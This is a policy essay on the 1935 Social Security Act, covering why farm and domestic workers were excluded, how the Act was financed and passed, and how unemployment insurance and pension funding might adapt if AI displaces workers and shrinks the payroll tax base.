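The Committee's own experts were the first to propose leaving out farm and household workers. Armstrong, Latimer and the economist J. Douglas Brown, who drafted the pension, pointed out that farms and households were small, scattered employers that often kept no accounts and paid partly in board and lodging. Witte agreed, but Perkins and Hopkins overruled the experts, and Roosevelt accepted the wider coverage.

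On 5 February 1935 Morgenthau, who had signed the Committee's report, told the House Ways and Means Committee that the Treasury might find it impossible to collect the tax from farm, domestic and casual workers. Perkins was in the room and had not expected this. The House committee then removed all three groups from coverage, according to Witte, "practically without dissent".

DeWitt slightly oversimplifies in concluding that the exclusion came from Morgenthau and not from any member of Congress. Representative Fred Vinson of Kentucky had already asked Witte whether leaving out the three groups would make the law easier to run. Morgenthau also told the committee, "I do not suggest that anybody be excluded", and said he hoped the Treasury would find a way to collect the tax.

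Vinson later told the House that a farmer who paid a man a dollar for a day's ploughing would have to hold back a penny, and that the worker would never build up a worthwhile pension. Withholding such small sums would have been a nuisance, but he was wrong about the pension. Under the formula that Congress enacted, a servant who earned $300 a year for 40 years would have had $12,000 of covered wages and a pension of $22.50 a month. That was more than the average state pension for the needy in 1934. Contributions on such low wages were tiny, so the fund would have paid for most of the pension.

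In Britain, employers bought stamps and stuck them in each worker's book, so the tax office could collect the tax without a payroll record from every household. The Committee's staff studied this method in October 1934 and rejected it as complicated and open to fraud. The final Act still allowed stamps, but the Treasury turned them down in 1936. Collection was therefore difficult but possible, and the government decided that covering these workers was not yet worth the effort.

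Foreign practice also supported limiting coverage at first. *Left Out* (Rodems and Shaefer, 2016) found that no compulsory unemployment scheme before 1935 had covered both farm and domestic workers when it began. Nearly a quarter of the Committee's staff reports on unemployment insurance were mainly about European schemes, so its experts knew this. Abraham Epstein, a campaigner who considered the bill too timid in other ways, told Congress that no country had dared to include these workers at first. But Britain added farm workers to its unemployment scheme in 1936, so foreign practice soon became an argument for including them. Morgenthau said he did not know the British practice, so it cannot have influenced him much directly.

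*Delineating Agriculture and Industry* (Rader 2023) offers an explanation for the exclusion of farmworkers that also helps explain other New Deal laws. In 1933 Congress put farming and industry under separate recovery laws, and farm interests of all kinds used the division to keep labour standards from applying to farms. The American Federation of Labor, which mostly organised skilled workers, did not fight for farmworkers. By 1935 many lawmakers outside the South were used to treating farm work as a separate matter.

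### How far the evidence settles it

The record supports DeWitt's account of who proposed the exclusion and what reasons they gave, but it cannot show that race played no part. The House committee decided in private, and a Southern member who wanted to keep Black labour cheap had no need to speak up when the Treasury was asking for much the same exclusion. Such silence is not evidence of a racial motive, though, and Northern members voted the same way.

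*Left Out* combines the evidence most convincingly. Racism had already pushed Black workers into farm labour and domestic service. Cautious officials then built a scheme around occupations that were easy to tax, which excluded most Black workers whether or not anyone intended it. Dubin (2024) still attributes the exclusion to white supremacy, and stresses that African Americans lacked political power. Most Black Southerners could not vote, so their representatives risked little by excluding them.

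Charles Houston, who testified on the bill for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, compared it in *Statement of Charles H. Houston* to a sieve with holes big enough for most Black Americans to fall through. Historical Thinking Matters' *NAACP Representative Testimony* also records his objection to a rule requiring people to have paid in before turning 60. Yet Houston conceded that collecting the tax from farm and domestic workers would use up most of the money. He wanted Congress to drop contributions and create a single federal benefit.

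Programmes that did not require a work record reached more Black families. *Race and the New Deal* cites political scientist Michael Brown's finding that Black Americans received a disproportionate share of early federal relief because they were more likely to be poor. But local officials had considerable discretion over relief, and some Georgia counties gave Black residents no relief at all. Dropping the work record requirement therefore helps only if officials apply the remaining rules fairly.

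### How coverage grew

Congress at first narrowed coverage. In 1939 it widened the definition of farm work, which removed another 550,000 to 850,000 workers from the pension scheme. Arthur Altmeyer, who ran the programme, kept pressing for farm coverage. The chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee told him that he would consider it when a working farmer came to ask for it.

In 1950 Congress extended coverage to farm and domestic workers who had a regular employer. In 1954 it added those who worked for several employers, along with self-employed farmers. The administrative problems were real. The Social Security Administration's staff grew from 12,000 to 25,000 during the 1950s, and one official called farm coverage one of the toughest things the agency ever did. Some employers also resisted, including a group of housewives in Marshall, Texas, who fought the tax on their servants up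 to the Supreme Court and lost in 1954.

DeWitt argues that excluded workers might not have felt deprived in 1935, citing this resistance and the many servants who preferred to keep their full wages. This is weak evidence, because someone earning a few dollars a week may need every cent now and still need a pension at 65. He acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of what farm workers themselves wanted.

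The delay did lasting harm. A servant who was 45 in 1937 would have worked until she was 58 before her main job counted toward a pension. Some domestic workers earned credits in other jobs, but only 13 percent of Black domestic workers had any covered earnings in the scheme's first few years, compared with 25 percent of white ones. Most of those with covered earnings would not have earned enough for a pension.

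Congress took much longer to extend unemployment insurance to farm and domestic workers, doing so only in 1976, 41 years after the Act. John McCormack of Massachusetts had warned Morgenthau in 1935 that workers left out at the start would be hard to add later. A 41-year delay is hard to justify by officials' need to learn the job, though a delay of 15 years might be.

### An employee, a freelancer and a graduate

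Ordinary unemployment insurance still depends on a work record. Applicants generally need enough wages from covered jobs over about a year. They must also have lost their work through no fault of their own and be looking for another job.

Suppose a customer-service supervisor earned $1,000 a week for ten years before her employer automated the department. If her state pays half her wage for 26 weeks, she can claim up to $13,000. In Florida, where the maximum has long been $275 a week and benefits can end after as few as 12 weeks, she might get only $3,300. A colleague with only two years of steady work at the same wage would usually get the same amount as her. She would have received more under the Committee's suggestion of extra weeks for long-serving workers.

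A freelance illustrator who earned $50,000 a year from publishers would normally get no unemployment benefits, because her clients paid her fees rather than wages and nobody paid unemployment tax on those fees. If she also taught an evening class as an employee, her wages from teaching might earn her a small benefit. If one client controlled how and when she worked, she could argue that she was really its employee, but she would have to win that dispute while she had little income.

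It is also harder to say when she became unemployed. Her commissions might fall from ten a month to four as publishers turn to AI, without anyone dismissing her. An insurer would have to decide how large a fall counts as a loss and whether she could have found other clients.

A graduate whom no firm has hired would also get nothing. Wages from a summer job probably would not qualify him. The Committee faced the same problem with people who had left school during the Depression and hardly worked since. It called the "army of unemployed youths" one of the country's gravest problems and wanted them to have a fair share of public jobs, with training for those who would benefit. The Act did not include employment assurance, so it provided very little for them.

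### How many unemployed people get benefits

In recent years, only between a quarter and a third of unemployed Americans have drawn benefits in a typical week. About half of the unemployed have lost a job or finished a temporary one. Most of the others quit, are returning to the workforce or are looking for a first job, and the system is generally not designed to pay them. Some people who lost a job also receive nothing because they have used up their weeks of benefits, do not meet their state's earnings requirement or never apply.

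Access is uneven within states too. In California, a larger share of unemployed people tends to receive benefits in richer counties, according to California Policy Lab's *National Academy of Social Insurance Unemployment Insurance Task Force Final Report* (2024). This is a problem for a programme meant to support people who lose their wages, because families in poorer counties probably have less to fall back on.

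The share of unemployed people who receive benefits would fall further if AI mainly reduced hiring. Suppose 30 of every 100 unemployed people receive benefits, and 20 graduates then fail to find a first job. There are now 120 unemployed people but still only 30 on benefits, so the share drops from 30 to 25 percent.

### What happened when the self-employed could claim

Pandemic Unemployment Assistance is the best American test of wider coverage. Congress created it in March 2020 for people who were out of work because of the pandemic and did not qualify for ordinary unemployment benefits. It covered the self-employed and people with short work records, and the federal government paid the full cost. The minimum weekly payment was half the state's average unemployment benefit, and for much of the time the federal government added a supplement.

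The illustrator could have claimed Pandemic Unemployment Assistance if the pandemic had cost her work. But if she had also taught the evening class, she might have had to take a small ordinary benefit based on her teaching wages alone. In December 2020 Congress let states pay an extra $100 a week to some people in this position. The graduate could have claimed only if the pandemic had cost him a job he was due to start, not if he had merely stopped getting interviews.

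The programme started paying quickly for a new benefit. The Labor Department's inspector general found that states took 38 days on average to make their first payments, whereas the 1935 Act made states collect contributions for two years before paying anyone. But 38 days is a long time for a family without savings, and many applicants waited much longer.

The number of people the programme reached is less certain. Weekly claims peaked at close to 15 million in August 2020, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that this figure was unreliable because someone who claimed for several past weeks at once could be counted several times. About 5 million claims remained when the programme ended in September 2021. Even the lower figure would be a large group to leave out of a system meant to protect people from unemployment.

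The Government Accountability Office estimated that fraud across all the pandemic unemployment programmes came to between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of the benefits paid. The Labor Department put improper payments in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance at about 36 percent, which is about $47 billion of the roughly $130 billion spent. Improper payments include fraud, mistakes and payments to people who could not document their eligibility.

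The design made fraud easy. At first, applicants could certify for themselves that they had lost work, and states had no employer who could confirm it. Applicants could also claim for earlier weeks, so a thief with a stolen identity might collect a large sum at once. Congress did not require proof of past work until the end of 2020. Much of the loss therefore came from building the programme in a few weeks with old computer systems. It does not show that insuring freelancers is unworkable, but it does suggest that a government should set up the checks in advance.

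Wider and longer benefits seem to have kept few people from working. The California researchers found that the sudden end of the pandemic programmes sharply reduced the share of unemployed people with benefits but had little effect on when claimants went back to work, though the job market was unusual at the time.

### Covering people without a work record

A jobseeker's allowance would pay a flat weekly amount to people who are looking for work but do not qualify for ordinary unemployment benefits. The 2026 unemployment bill includes one, and Senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet proposed $250 a week in an earlier draft in 2021. If the allowance paid that amount for 26 weeks, each person would receive at most $6,500, or $6.5 billion for a million people.

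This would suit the graduate, who has no former wage, better than the illustrator. For him, a flat amount is as fair as any other, but $250 would replace only about 26 percent of the illustrator's former earnings. She would do better with insurance that based her benefit on her past profits and was paid for by a contribution collected with her income tax. The self-employed already pay for their pensions this way, so the collection problem that worried Morgenthau is much smaller today.

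The contribution would probably have to be compulsory. If freelancers could choose, illustrators who expected AI to take their work would join, while plumbers with full order books would stay out, and the fund would soon need higher contributions or a subsidy. Checking claims would still be hard. A freelancer can delay sending an invoice to make a bad month look worse, so the fund should compare her income over several months with her average for the past two or three years.

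A flat allowance would give some money to graduates whose parents could easily support them, and some recipients would search less hard for work. A means test would reduce the first problem, but it would also delay payments and discourage people from applying. The allowance's low amount and time limit seem a better protection against both problems.

Monroe (2026), in *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*, recommends preparing for disruption from AI by investing in programmes that make households more resilient. Unemployment offices could help by telling claimants about other support. In December 2020 California's office sent its claimants a message about food assistance, and nearly 40,000 people applied in one day. Many presumably had not known they could get it. Young people who have never claimed benefits would not receive such messages, so schools and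 colleges would have to tell them about an allowance.

A universal payment would reach all three workers without these checks, but it would cost far more. Cash alone would not give the graduate work experience, so an allowance for new jobseekers would be more useful if it led to a public job or a paid traineeship after, say, three months.

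## Raising the money

Other people's contributions or taxes have to pay for an allowance for a graduate with no work record. Old-age insurance had a much larger version of this problem, because in 1937 nobody had a record, and people in their late fifties would reach 65 after paying very little. The Committee on Economic Security wanted general taxation to cover the shortfall, starting about thirty years later. Roosevelt and his Treasury Secretary, Henry Morgenthau, insisted that the payroll tax cover everything. This probably made the pension harder to cut, but it also tied the pension to wages, which is a serious weakness if machines take over much of the work.

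### Paying for people who had not paid in

The Committee calculated that a 4 percent contribution on wages of $100 a month would buy a pension of only $2.58 a month for someone who started contributing at 60 and paid for six years. Someone who started at 50 and paid for fifteen would get $10.19. These sums were too small to live on, so under one of the Committee's proposals the first retirees at that wage would get $15 a month.

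The unearned part would have cost the government about $500 million a year if it had paid as it went along. The Committee preferred to wait until 1965, when payments would begin to exceed the fund's income. Waiting would cost more, because at 3 percent interest a debt of $500 million grows to more than $1.2 billion in thirty years. The Committee admitted that this would burden future generations, but it thought the alternative was worse because younger workers would then pay for their own pensions and a large part of their elders'.

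| Plan | Payroll tax, employer and worker together | Money from general taxation | Expected reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee's plan | 1 percent from 1937, reaching 5 percent in 1957 | From about 1965, rising above $1.4 billion a year by 1980 | $15.25 billion |
| Committee's faster version | 2 percent from 1937, reaching 5 percent in 1952 | $350 million a year less in the end | $28.2 billion |
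| Paying the unearned part at once | The Committee's rates | About $500 million a year from the start | About $75 billion |
| The Act | 2 percent from 1937, reaching 6 percent in 1949 | None | About $47 billion by 1980 |

Morgenthau asked Congress for the higher rates in his testimony of February 1935. He said the country could not safely count on future taxpayers to give such large sums to the old. Frances Perkins later recalled that Roosevelt had objected to leaving Congress a deficit to meet in 1980. Fairness was another argument against subsidizing the pension from general taxation. The pension excluded about half of all workers, so farmhands would have helped pay for machinists' pensions.

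The two plans differed less than they seem to. A reserve of $47 billion earning 3 percent would bring in $1.41 billion a year, almost exactly what the Committee had expected the Treasury to contribute by 1980. The reserve was to hold government bonds, so taxpayers would have provided that money either way, as interest under the Act or as a subsidy under the Committee's plan. The Act's reserve would have made future taxpayers better off only if the government used the early surpluses to repay private lenders.

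### What $144 bought

Under the 1935 formula, a worker earning $100 a month would get a monthly pension of $17.50 after five years of covered work and $42.50 after thirty. In the five years from January 1937, he and his employer would together have paid 2 percent of his wages for three years and 3 percent for two, a total of $144. His pension would have returned that sum in less than nine months, and a man of 65 could then expect to live another 11 or 12 years. The Committee estimated that a man needed about $3,300 at 65 to buy an income of $25 a month for life. At that price, a pension of $17.50 a month was worth $2,310, or sixteen times what he and his employer had paid in.

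Over thirty years they would have paid in $1,800, which would have grown to about $2,700 at 3 percent interest. The pension of $42.50 was worth about $5,600, so even this worker would have paid for only about half of it. Part of the rest came from people who died before 65, whose families received just 3½ percent of their covered wages, and part came from young, well-paid workers. Someone who earned $250 a month for 45 years would have built up roughly $14,000 for a pension worth about $11,200.

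In the early decades, pensions were mostly a transfer from younger workers to older ones rather than a return of retirees' own savings, so critics could fairly call the language of "contributions" and insurance misleading. But a pension based strictly on what each worker had paid in would have left people who were 60 in 1937 with a dollar or two a month.

### Why Roosevelt wanted contributions

Kahn and Hastings (2026) report in *Sound, Needy, and Patriotic Legislation* that Roosevelt wanted all the programmes to be self-supporting, without money from general taxes. Roosevelt (1934) gave one reason in his *Address To Advisory Committee On Economic Security*, where he argued that even a moderate pension for everybody costs so much that a government paying for it from taxes has to impose a means test. He also said there that unemployment insurance must be funded by "contributions, not taxes".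 The law made employers and workers pay either way, so the distinction was about what people believed they were getting for their money.

Roosevelt was franker in 1941, when Luther Gulick, an expert on public administration, suggested that the government might drop the payroll taxes if another depression came. By Gulick's account, Roosevelt agreed with him on the economics but said that the taxes had always been about politics. Roosevelt said they gave contributors a "legal, moral, and political right" to their benefits, and that with them in place "no damn politician" could ever scrap the programme.

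Roosevelt was mostly right about the politics. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed cutting retirement benefits by a quarter, and Congress refused. Kahn and Hastings report that 77 percent of Republicans and 83 percent of Democrats oppose benefit cuts today. Workers' legal right to a pension is weaker than Roosevelt suggested. The Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that they have no contractual claim to one, and in 1983 Congress reduced future pensions by raising the retirement age.

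It is also hard to know how much of this loyalty comes from the contributions. Civil War veterans had very expensive pensions paid from general taxation, and politicians did not dare cut those either. Pensioners vote, and most people hope to be pensioners one day. An income for unemployed people in their thirties would not have the same advantage, so a record of contributions may matter more for them than for the old.

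### The objections, and what Congress changed in 1939

The payroll tax took the same percentage of all wages up to $3,000 a year and nothing above that. In 1937 a man who earned $600 paid $6, or 1 percent of his wages, while an executive who earned $30,000 paid $30, or 0.1 percent. If employers recovered their half of the tax through lower wages, the worker effectively paid closer to 2 percent. Abraham Epstein, the pension campaigner, wanted the rich to pay more through general taxation, which few ordinary workers paid directly in the 1930s.

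The Committee defended workers' contributions as a "self-respecting method" of providing for old age, and argued that many workers would no longer have to support their parents. The second point is true in the long run, but in 1937 a worker paid the new tax and still had to support his parents. The pension formula favoured low earners, but a pension that started in 1960 would not help a worker feed his children in 1937.

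A second objection concerned timing. In 1937 the government collected about $765 million in payroll taxes for old-age insurance and paid out only about $1 million, in lump sums. Later that year the economy fell into a new recession. The tax equaled a little under 1 percent of national output, so it probably made the recession worse, but it was not the main cause. Congress had paid veterans a bonus in 1936 that was much larger than the 1937 tax and did not repeat it, the government was cutting other spending, and the Federal Reserve had required banks to hold more of their money in reserve.

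Republicans attacked the reserve. A fund of $47 billion would have been larger than the whole federal debt in 1935, so the Treasury might have run out of bonds to sell it. Alf Landon, who ran against Roosevelt in 1936, called the scheme a cruel hoax because the government would take workers' cash and leave the fund holding only promises. He was partly right, since future taxpayers have to pay off the bonds, but a government bond is still a real asset for a pensioner.

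Congress responded in 1939 mostly by spending the money sooner. According to Kahn and Hastings, it brought monthly pensions forward by two years, added benefits for wives, and moved to a pay-as-you-go system in which current workers pay for current pensioners. Widows and children also gained benefits. Morgenthau changed his mind and wanted a reserve of no more than three times the highest yearly cost expected in the near future. Congress also cancelled the tax increase due in 1940 and kept postponing later ones, so the combined rate stayed at 2 percent until 1950.

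The new formula used average monthly wages instead of the total earned over a career. The basic pension was 40 percent of the first $50 of the average wage and 10 percent of the next $200, plus 1 percent of that sum for each year of covered work. For the worker on $100 a month it made this difference:

| Time in covered work | 1935 pension | 1939 pension, single | 1939 pension, with a wife of 65 or over |
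|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $17.50 | $26.25 | $39.38 |
| 30 years | $42.50 | $32.50 | $48.75 |

A man close to retirement gained whether or not he was married, while a young single man lost $10 a month from his future pension. The changes therefore dealt with the reserve and the loss of spending by giving more to people who had paid in least. This weakened the link between contributions and benefits that Roosevelt had valued. The changes did little to answer the complaint about low wages. Poorly paid workers got a better formula and a postponed tax increase, but the tax still applied from the first dollar they earned.

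### A tax on wages when wages shrink

Pay-as-you-go financing works well while total wages grow. Under the 1935 Act, the combined payroll tax rate for employers and workers would have stopped rising at 6 percent. It is now 12.4 percent, for a programme that also covers survivors and disabled workers. The tax applies only to wages.

Suppose a country has an income of $100, of which workers receive $60. A 10 percent payroll tax raises $6. If AI shifts income to the owners of machines and software until workers receive $45, the same tax raises $4.50, a quarter less. To raise $6 again, the government would have to increase the rate to 13.3 percent, taking the extra money from workers, whose share of income had just fallen.

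Growth could make up the difference. If AI increased the country's income by a third, to $133, workers' 45 percent share would again be $60 and the tax would again raise $6. Whether that is enough depends on how workers lose their share, because American pensions for new retirees follow average wages. If everyone's pay stagnates, future pensions do too, which protects the fund at the pensioners' expense. If AI eliminates jobs but leaves the remaining workers well paid, the tax brings in less and the pensions owed do not fall.

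Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, work out the limit for any tax on labour. In their model, which holds the stock of capital fixed, the most that such a tax can raise is

maximum revenue as a share of output = labour's share ÷ (1 + *e* × labour's share)

where *e* measures how strongly people change their hours when their take-home pay changes. If *e* is 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of output when workers receive 60 percent of income, and 18 percent when they receive 20 percent. No government would want to tax at the maximum, because the rates needed are 77 and 91 percent. The formula matters because raising rates cannot save a labour tax once labour's share becomes small.

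Social Security is already in financial trouble for reasons other than AI. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *1983 v. 2032*, the 2026 Trustees Report on the programme's finances projects that the trust fund for old-age and survivors' pensions will run out in 2032. Benefits would then fall automatically by around 20 percent unless Congress acted, because the law bars the programme from borrowing or using general revenue to cover a shortfall. The reserve now equals 153 percent of a year's costs, down from a peak of 400 percent in 2010. The trustees expect it to drop below 100 percent in 2028.

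The causes include the retirement of the large generation born after the Second World War and a long delay in adjusting taxes or benefits. Another cause, which resembles what AI might do, is that income shifted beyond the reach of the payroll tax. In 1983 the tax covered 90 percent of all wages, and Congress expected that to continue. But between 1983 and 2000, pay rose by 62 percent for people above the taxable limit and by 17 percent for everyone else. The tax now covers only 82.5 percent of wages. The Roosevelt Institute estimates the loss at $112 billion in 2025, equal to 9 percent of the $1.233 trillion the tax raised that year. The fund lost this revenue even though income moved only from ordinary workers to highly paid ones.

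Recent recessions also give some idea of how displacement could affect the fund. In one year of the recession that began in 2007, the date when the fund was expected to run out moved four years closer, and it never moved back. The 2020 recession destroyed many more jobs but had no lasting effect on the date, which the Roosevelt Institute attributes to generous federal aid and a fast recovery. If workers displaced by AI take years to find comparable jobs, the effect on the fund would probably be similar to what happened after 2007.

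### Where else the money could come from

If labour's share fell by a quarter, as in the example above, Social Security would lose about $308 billion a year at its 2025 size. The table shows roughly what each source would have to provide to fill that gap.

| Source | What would raise $308 billion a year | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A higher payroll tax | A rate of about 16.5 percent instead of 12.4 | It falls on the workers who are losing income |
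| Tax on capital income | At least 8 percentage points more on corporate profits of about $4 trillion | Some investors would invest less or move their profits abroad |
| Tax on consumption | About 1.5 percent on all consumer spending, or 3 percent on half of it | It hits poor households unless they get some of it back |
| Tax on AI use | 10 percent on sales of about $3.1 trillion | The AI industry sells nothing like that much yet |
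| Public ownership of shares | A fund of $7.7 trillion paying out 4 percent | The government has to acquire the shares first |

The simplest way to raise money is to tax more of existing wages. Taxing 90 percent of wages, as the program once did, would fill more than a third of Social Security's funding gap. The Roosevelt Institute also suggests charging firms a fee for each contractor they use, with a higher fee per contractor for firms that use many. This would recover some of what the fund loses when companies replace employees with freelancers, but neither measure helps if they replace employees with software.

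OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". The full paper, as quoted in InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets* (2026), warned that AI could increase profits and capital gains, reduce reliance on wages, and so "erode the tax base" behind Social Security and other programmes. It suggested higher taxes on capital gains at the top, on corporate income or on sustained returns from AI, and possibly "taxes related to automated labor", as quoted in Fortune (2026).

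To OpenAI's credit, some of these taxes would fall on its own investors and customers. But OpenAI says only that policymakers "could" do these things, which commits the company to very little. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* advises readers to suspect self-interest in whatever big technology firms propose, but still argues that this paper deserves to be taken seriously.

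**Capital income.** Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the normal return on an investment from "rents", meaning profit beyond what was needed to make the investment worthwhile. Suppose investors need a 6 percent return to build a data centre. If it earns 6 percent and the government takes a third of that, they won't build another. If it earns 30 percent because no competitor can get the same chips or data, the government could take most of the extra 24 percentage points and the data centre would still be worth building. In practice, tax officials can't easily tell the two apart, because a 30 percent return may be compensation for the risk of an investment that fails four times out of five.

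An easier first step would be to stop favouring machines over people in the tax system. The Committee compared employers' pension contributions to the money they set aside for wear on their equipment, but the tax system now treats the two quite differently. A firm pays 6.2 percent of a clerk's wage to Social Security on top of the wage. If it borrows to buy equipment that replaces her, it can often deduct the interest and write off the cost quickly. Korinek and Lockwood note that the effective tax on such an investment can be negative. Removing that subsidy would raise some money and would not require a definition of a robot.

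Korinek and Lockwood think consumption taxes should become the main source of revenue as labour's share of income falls. With a 25 percent sales tax, a person with $100 can buy goods worth $80 and pays $20 in tax. The tax is the same whether the $100 came from wages, dividends or an inheritance, so the owners of AI companies pay it whenever they spend. Unlike a tax on investment income, it doesn't reduce the reward for saving.

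A consumption tax is less attractive than the model suggests, because an owner who reinvests nearly everything may pay little for decades, and because poor families spend all they have, so the tax takes a larger share of their income. Korinek and Lockwood address the burden on poor families by paying everyone an equal sum out of the revenue. If the tax were 10 percent and the payment $2,000, someone who bought $15,000 of goods would pay $1,500 and come out $500 ahead, while someone who bought $100,000 worth would lose $8,000. Retired people who had already paid income tax on their savings could fairly complain about being taxed again when they spent them.

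They also consider a more distant future in which AI systems control most of the capital and reinvest most of what they produce. Consumers would buy little of that output, so a consumption tax would miss most of it. In a simple version of their model, the government should instead tax the AI systems' capital each year at the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4 percent. This is speculative, and nobody needs to design that tax now.

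**Robots and AI use.** Bill Gates proposed in 2017 taxing a robot at the same level as the worker it replaced. For a worker on $50,000, the Social Security part would be $6,200 a year. The tax is simple to apply when one machine does one person's job, but harder when the replaced workers can't be clearly identified. A customer-service system may take over a third of the tasks of 60 people, some of whom move to other work, and a new firm that never employed anyone has no replaced workers on which to base the tax.

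The government could tax tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure use, without having to count lost jobs. Representative Casar's jobs bill would raise its money this way. Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services only when households buy them for their own use, and would exempt businesses. If businesses were taxed too, a furniture maker would pay tax on the AI that designs a chair, the shop would pay it on the AI that manages its stock, and the customer would pay for both in the price. Witte criticized Townsend's tax on every transaction for the same reason. Exempting businesses keeps the tax from discouraging useful investment, but it also exempts most of the AI that replaces workers. The remaining tax works like a sales tax on one product, and a general sales tax would raise far more.

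There is one good argument for taxing business use anyway. Korinek and Lockwood cite a finding by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that, when redistribution is costly, a tax on machines that replace labour can steer companies towards inventions that make workers more productive. They say the effect disappears once labour has lost most of its value. Such a tax might therefore be useful for a while to slow automation, but it is a poor way to fund a pension system.

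### Buying a share of the profits

A public wealth fund earns more when profits rise, so it would gain from the same shift from wages to profits that shrinks payroll tax revenue. Morgenthau's reserve would not have gained, because it was to hold government bonds. OpenAI proposes a fund that AI companies would help pay for at the start. According to InvestmentNews, it would invest in AI firms and businesses that use AI, and give every citizen a stake.

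What the fund gains, and who pays for it, depends on how it gets its shares. If the government buys them at the market price, it pays for all the AI profits that investors already expect, and it makes an unusual gain only if profits exceed those expectations. The fund would then be a form of insurance, as Korinek and Lockwood describe it, paying most in the future where wages matter least. If companies give the fund shares for free, existing shareholders bear the cost, much as they would under a one-off tax on their wealth. Economists like such taxes in theory because nobody can avoid them by investing less, provided everyone believes the government will never repeat them.

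*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, July 2026) reported that OpenAI was offering the federal government a stake and hoped other AI companies would give up similar stakes. Households might then receive shares through the savings accounts known as Trump accounts. Anthropic has supported capital accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. A gift of shares would be quick but is unlikely to be large enough. If AI companies were together worth $5 trillion and gave up 5 percent, the fund would hold $250 billion in shares and could pay out $10 billion a year, about 3 percent of the $308 billion gap.

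A government that depends on a company's share price to pay its citizens also has a conflict of interest, because it has a reason to approve a risky product or protect the company from competitors. Axios noted that the White House was then deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. Writing about Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for an AI wealth fund, Fortune (2026) asked who would choose the companies and what would happen if they failed to stay competitive. A fund that held a small part of every large company would reduce these problems. It would gain less from a boom in AI companies, but it would still profit if AI made other businesses richer.

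Roosevelt's question about who can take the money away also applies here. People who have never had a job cannot build up a claim through payroll contributions, but owning part of a public fund might give them one. But in 2016 Alaska's governor cut the yearly dividend from the state's oil fund roughly in half to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. A government would find it harder to take back shares held in personal accounts, though some people would sell them early if allowed and have nothing left when they lost their jobs.

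## Passing the law and starting the payments

Congress must create benefits before a record of contributions or a public fund can protect them. It passed the Social Security Act in 1935 by 371 to 33 in the House and 77 to 6 in the Senate. By then the country had been in depression for more than five years, and Congress had let a very similar unemployment bill die only a year earlier. Mass unemployment clearly mattered, but it does not explain why the law passed in 1935 rather than in 1931 or 1934.

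Scholars disagree about who was most responsible for the law. Some credit officials who had a plan ready, and others credit the old people and unemployed workers who were demanding help. A third group argues that large companies and their experts shaped the law.

### Officials with a plan ready

In early 1934 Thomas Eliot, a lawyer at the Department of Labor, spent three weeks drafting an unemployment bill with Paul Raushenbush, who ran the Wisconsin scheme. Senator Wagner and Representative David Lewis of Maryland introduced it that February. It would have taxed the payrolls of firms with ten or more employees at 5 percent and offered the same kind of tax credit as the final Act. Witte recounts that leading specialists, the American Federation of Labor and half a dozen employers all supported it. Roosevelt endorsed the bill in a letter but left it off the list of bills he insisted on, and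 it never got out of committee.

On 8 June 1934 Roosevelt instead promised Congress a broader programme for the following winter. Eliot (1961) suggested two reasons. First, if Roosevelt had pushed the unemployment bill, he might also have had to accept a popular bill for state pensions that set almost no standards for the states. Second, congressional elections were due in November. The recovery had stalled, and Roosevelt could campaign on economic security without defending any details, because a committee was still studying them. His party gained seats in both houses, which rarely happens to a president's party at midterm.

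The cabinet members were under pressure to keep the promise. By December 1934 the staff had not finished any of the final reports, and the experts still disagreed. According to Witte, in *25th Anniversary*, Perkins kept reminding her colleagues that they had put the president "out on a limb" and had to reach unanimous decisions. They put the old unemployment bill into the new one with few changes.

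Preparation by officials explains unemployment insurance well, but old-age insurance much less well. No American state had a contributory pension for the general public, and Eliot recalled that in the summer of 1934 nobody knew what the programme would contain beyond means-tested pensions. Preparation also doesn't explain why Congress agreed in 1935, since officials had offered it nearly the same unemployment plan the year before.

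### Pressure from old people and the unemployed

At its peak, the Townsend movement had 8,000 clubs and two million members, according to UCI School of Social Sciences' *The Townsend Plan* (2024), which introduces the sociologist Edwin Amenta's work on the movement. By the late 1930s, more than 100 members of Congress belonged to a Townsend caucus.

But the movement grew too late to have started the 1935 law. Townsend published his idea in September 1933 and began organising clubs in the summer of 1934, after Roosevelt had made his promise. That November, Roosevelt said in a speech that he did not know whether the time was right for federal legislation on old-age security. Newspapers protested, and officials quickly gave assurances that pensions would stay in the programme. Townsend's supporters also sent many letters, but Amenta found that these arrived well after the assurances. He concluded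 that it was hard to identify anything the movement did in Washington that improved old-age benefits in 1935.

The votes also suggest that the radical plans had little support in the House. The Townsend Plan got 56 votes and the Lundeen bill for the unemployed got 40. More than half of each plan's votes came from conservatives who opposed any social insurance and presumably hoped to wreck the official bill.

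Witte thought the Townsend movement had delayed the Act. Old people who wanted $200 a month did not campaign for the smaller official pensions, and many members of Congress feared that voting for these would only make them enemies. In May 1935, however, he warned the Senate Finance Committee that Congress might have to accept something like the Townsend Plan if the bill failed. The committee came within a vote or two of removing old-age insurance, so his warning may have helped keep it in, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

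Popular pressure had more effect on the means-tested pensions. Eliot put them in Title I because Congress cared about them most. Amenta, Caren and Olasky (2005), in *Age for Leisure?*, tested the pension movement's influence on state Old-Age Assistance and on a 1939 Senate vote for generous pensions. They argue that this influence depended on the political setting as well as the movement's size and tactics. The movement's influence helps explain why politicians wanted to give old people money, but not why they added a payroll tax for pensions that would not start for years.

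### Companies and their experts

Domhoff argues in *How Corporate Moderates Created the Social Security Act* that executives of large companies, and experts who worked for them, shaped the act's most important principles. Much of his evidence concerns Industrial Relations Counselors, a consulting firm that John D. Rockefeller Jr. largely funded. Murray Latimer had worked there before he helped draft the old-age pension. Bryce Stewart, the firm's research director, led the Committee on Economic Security's study of unemployment. The Committee put almost all of his research staff on its payroll and let them keep working for the firm in New York.

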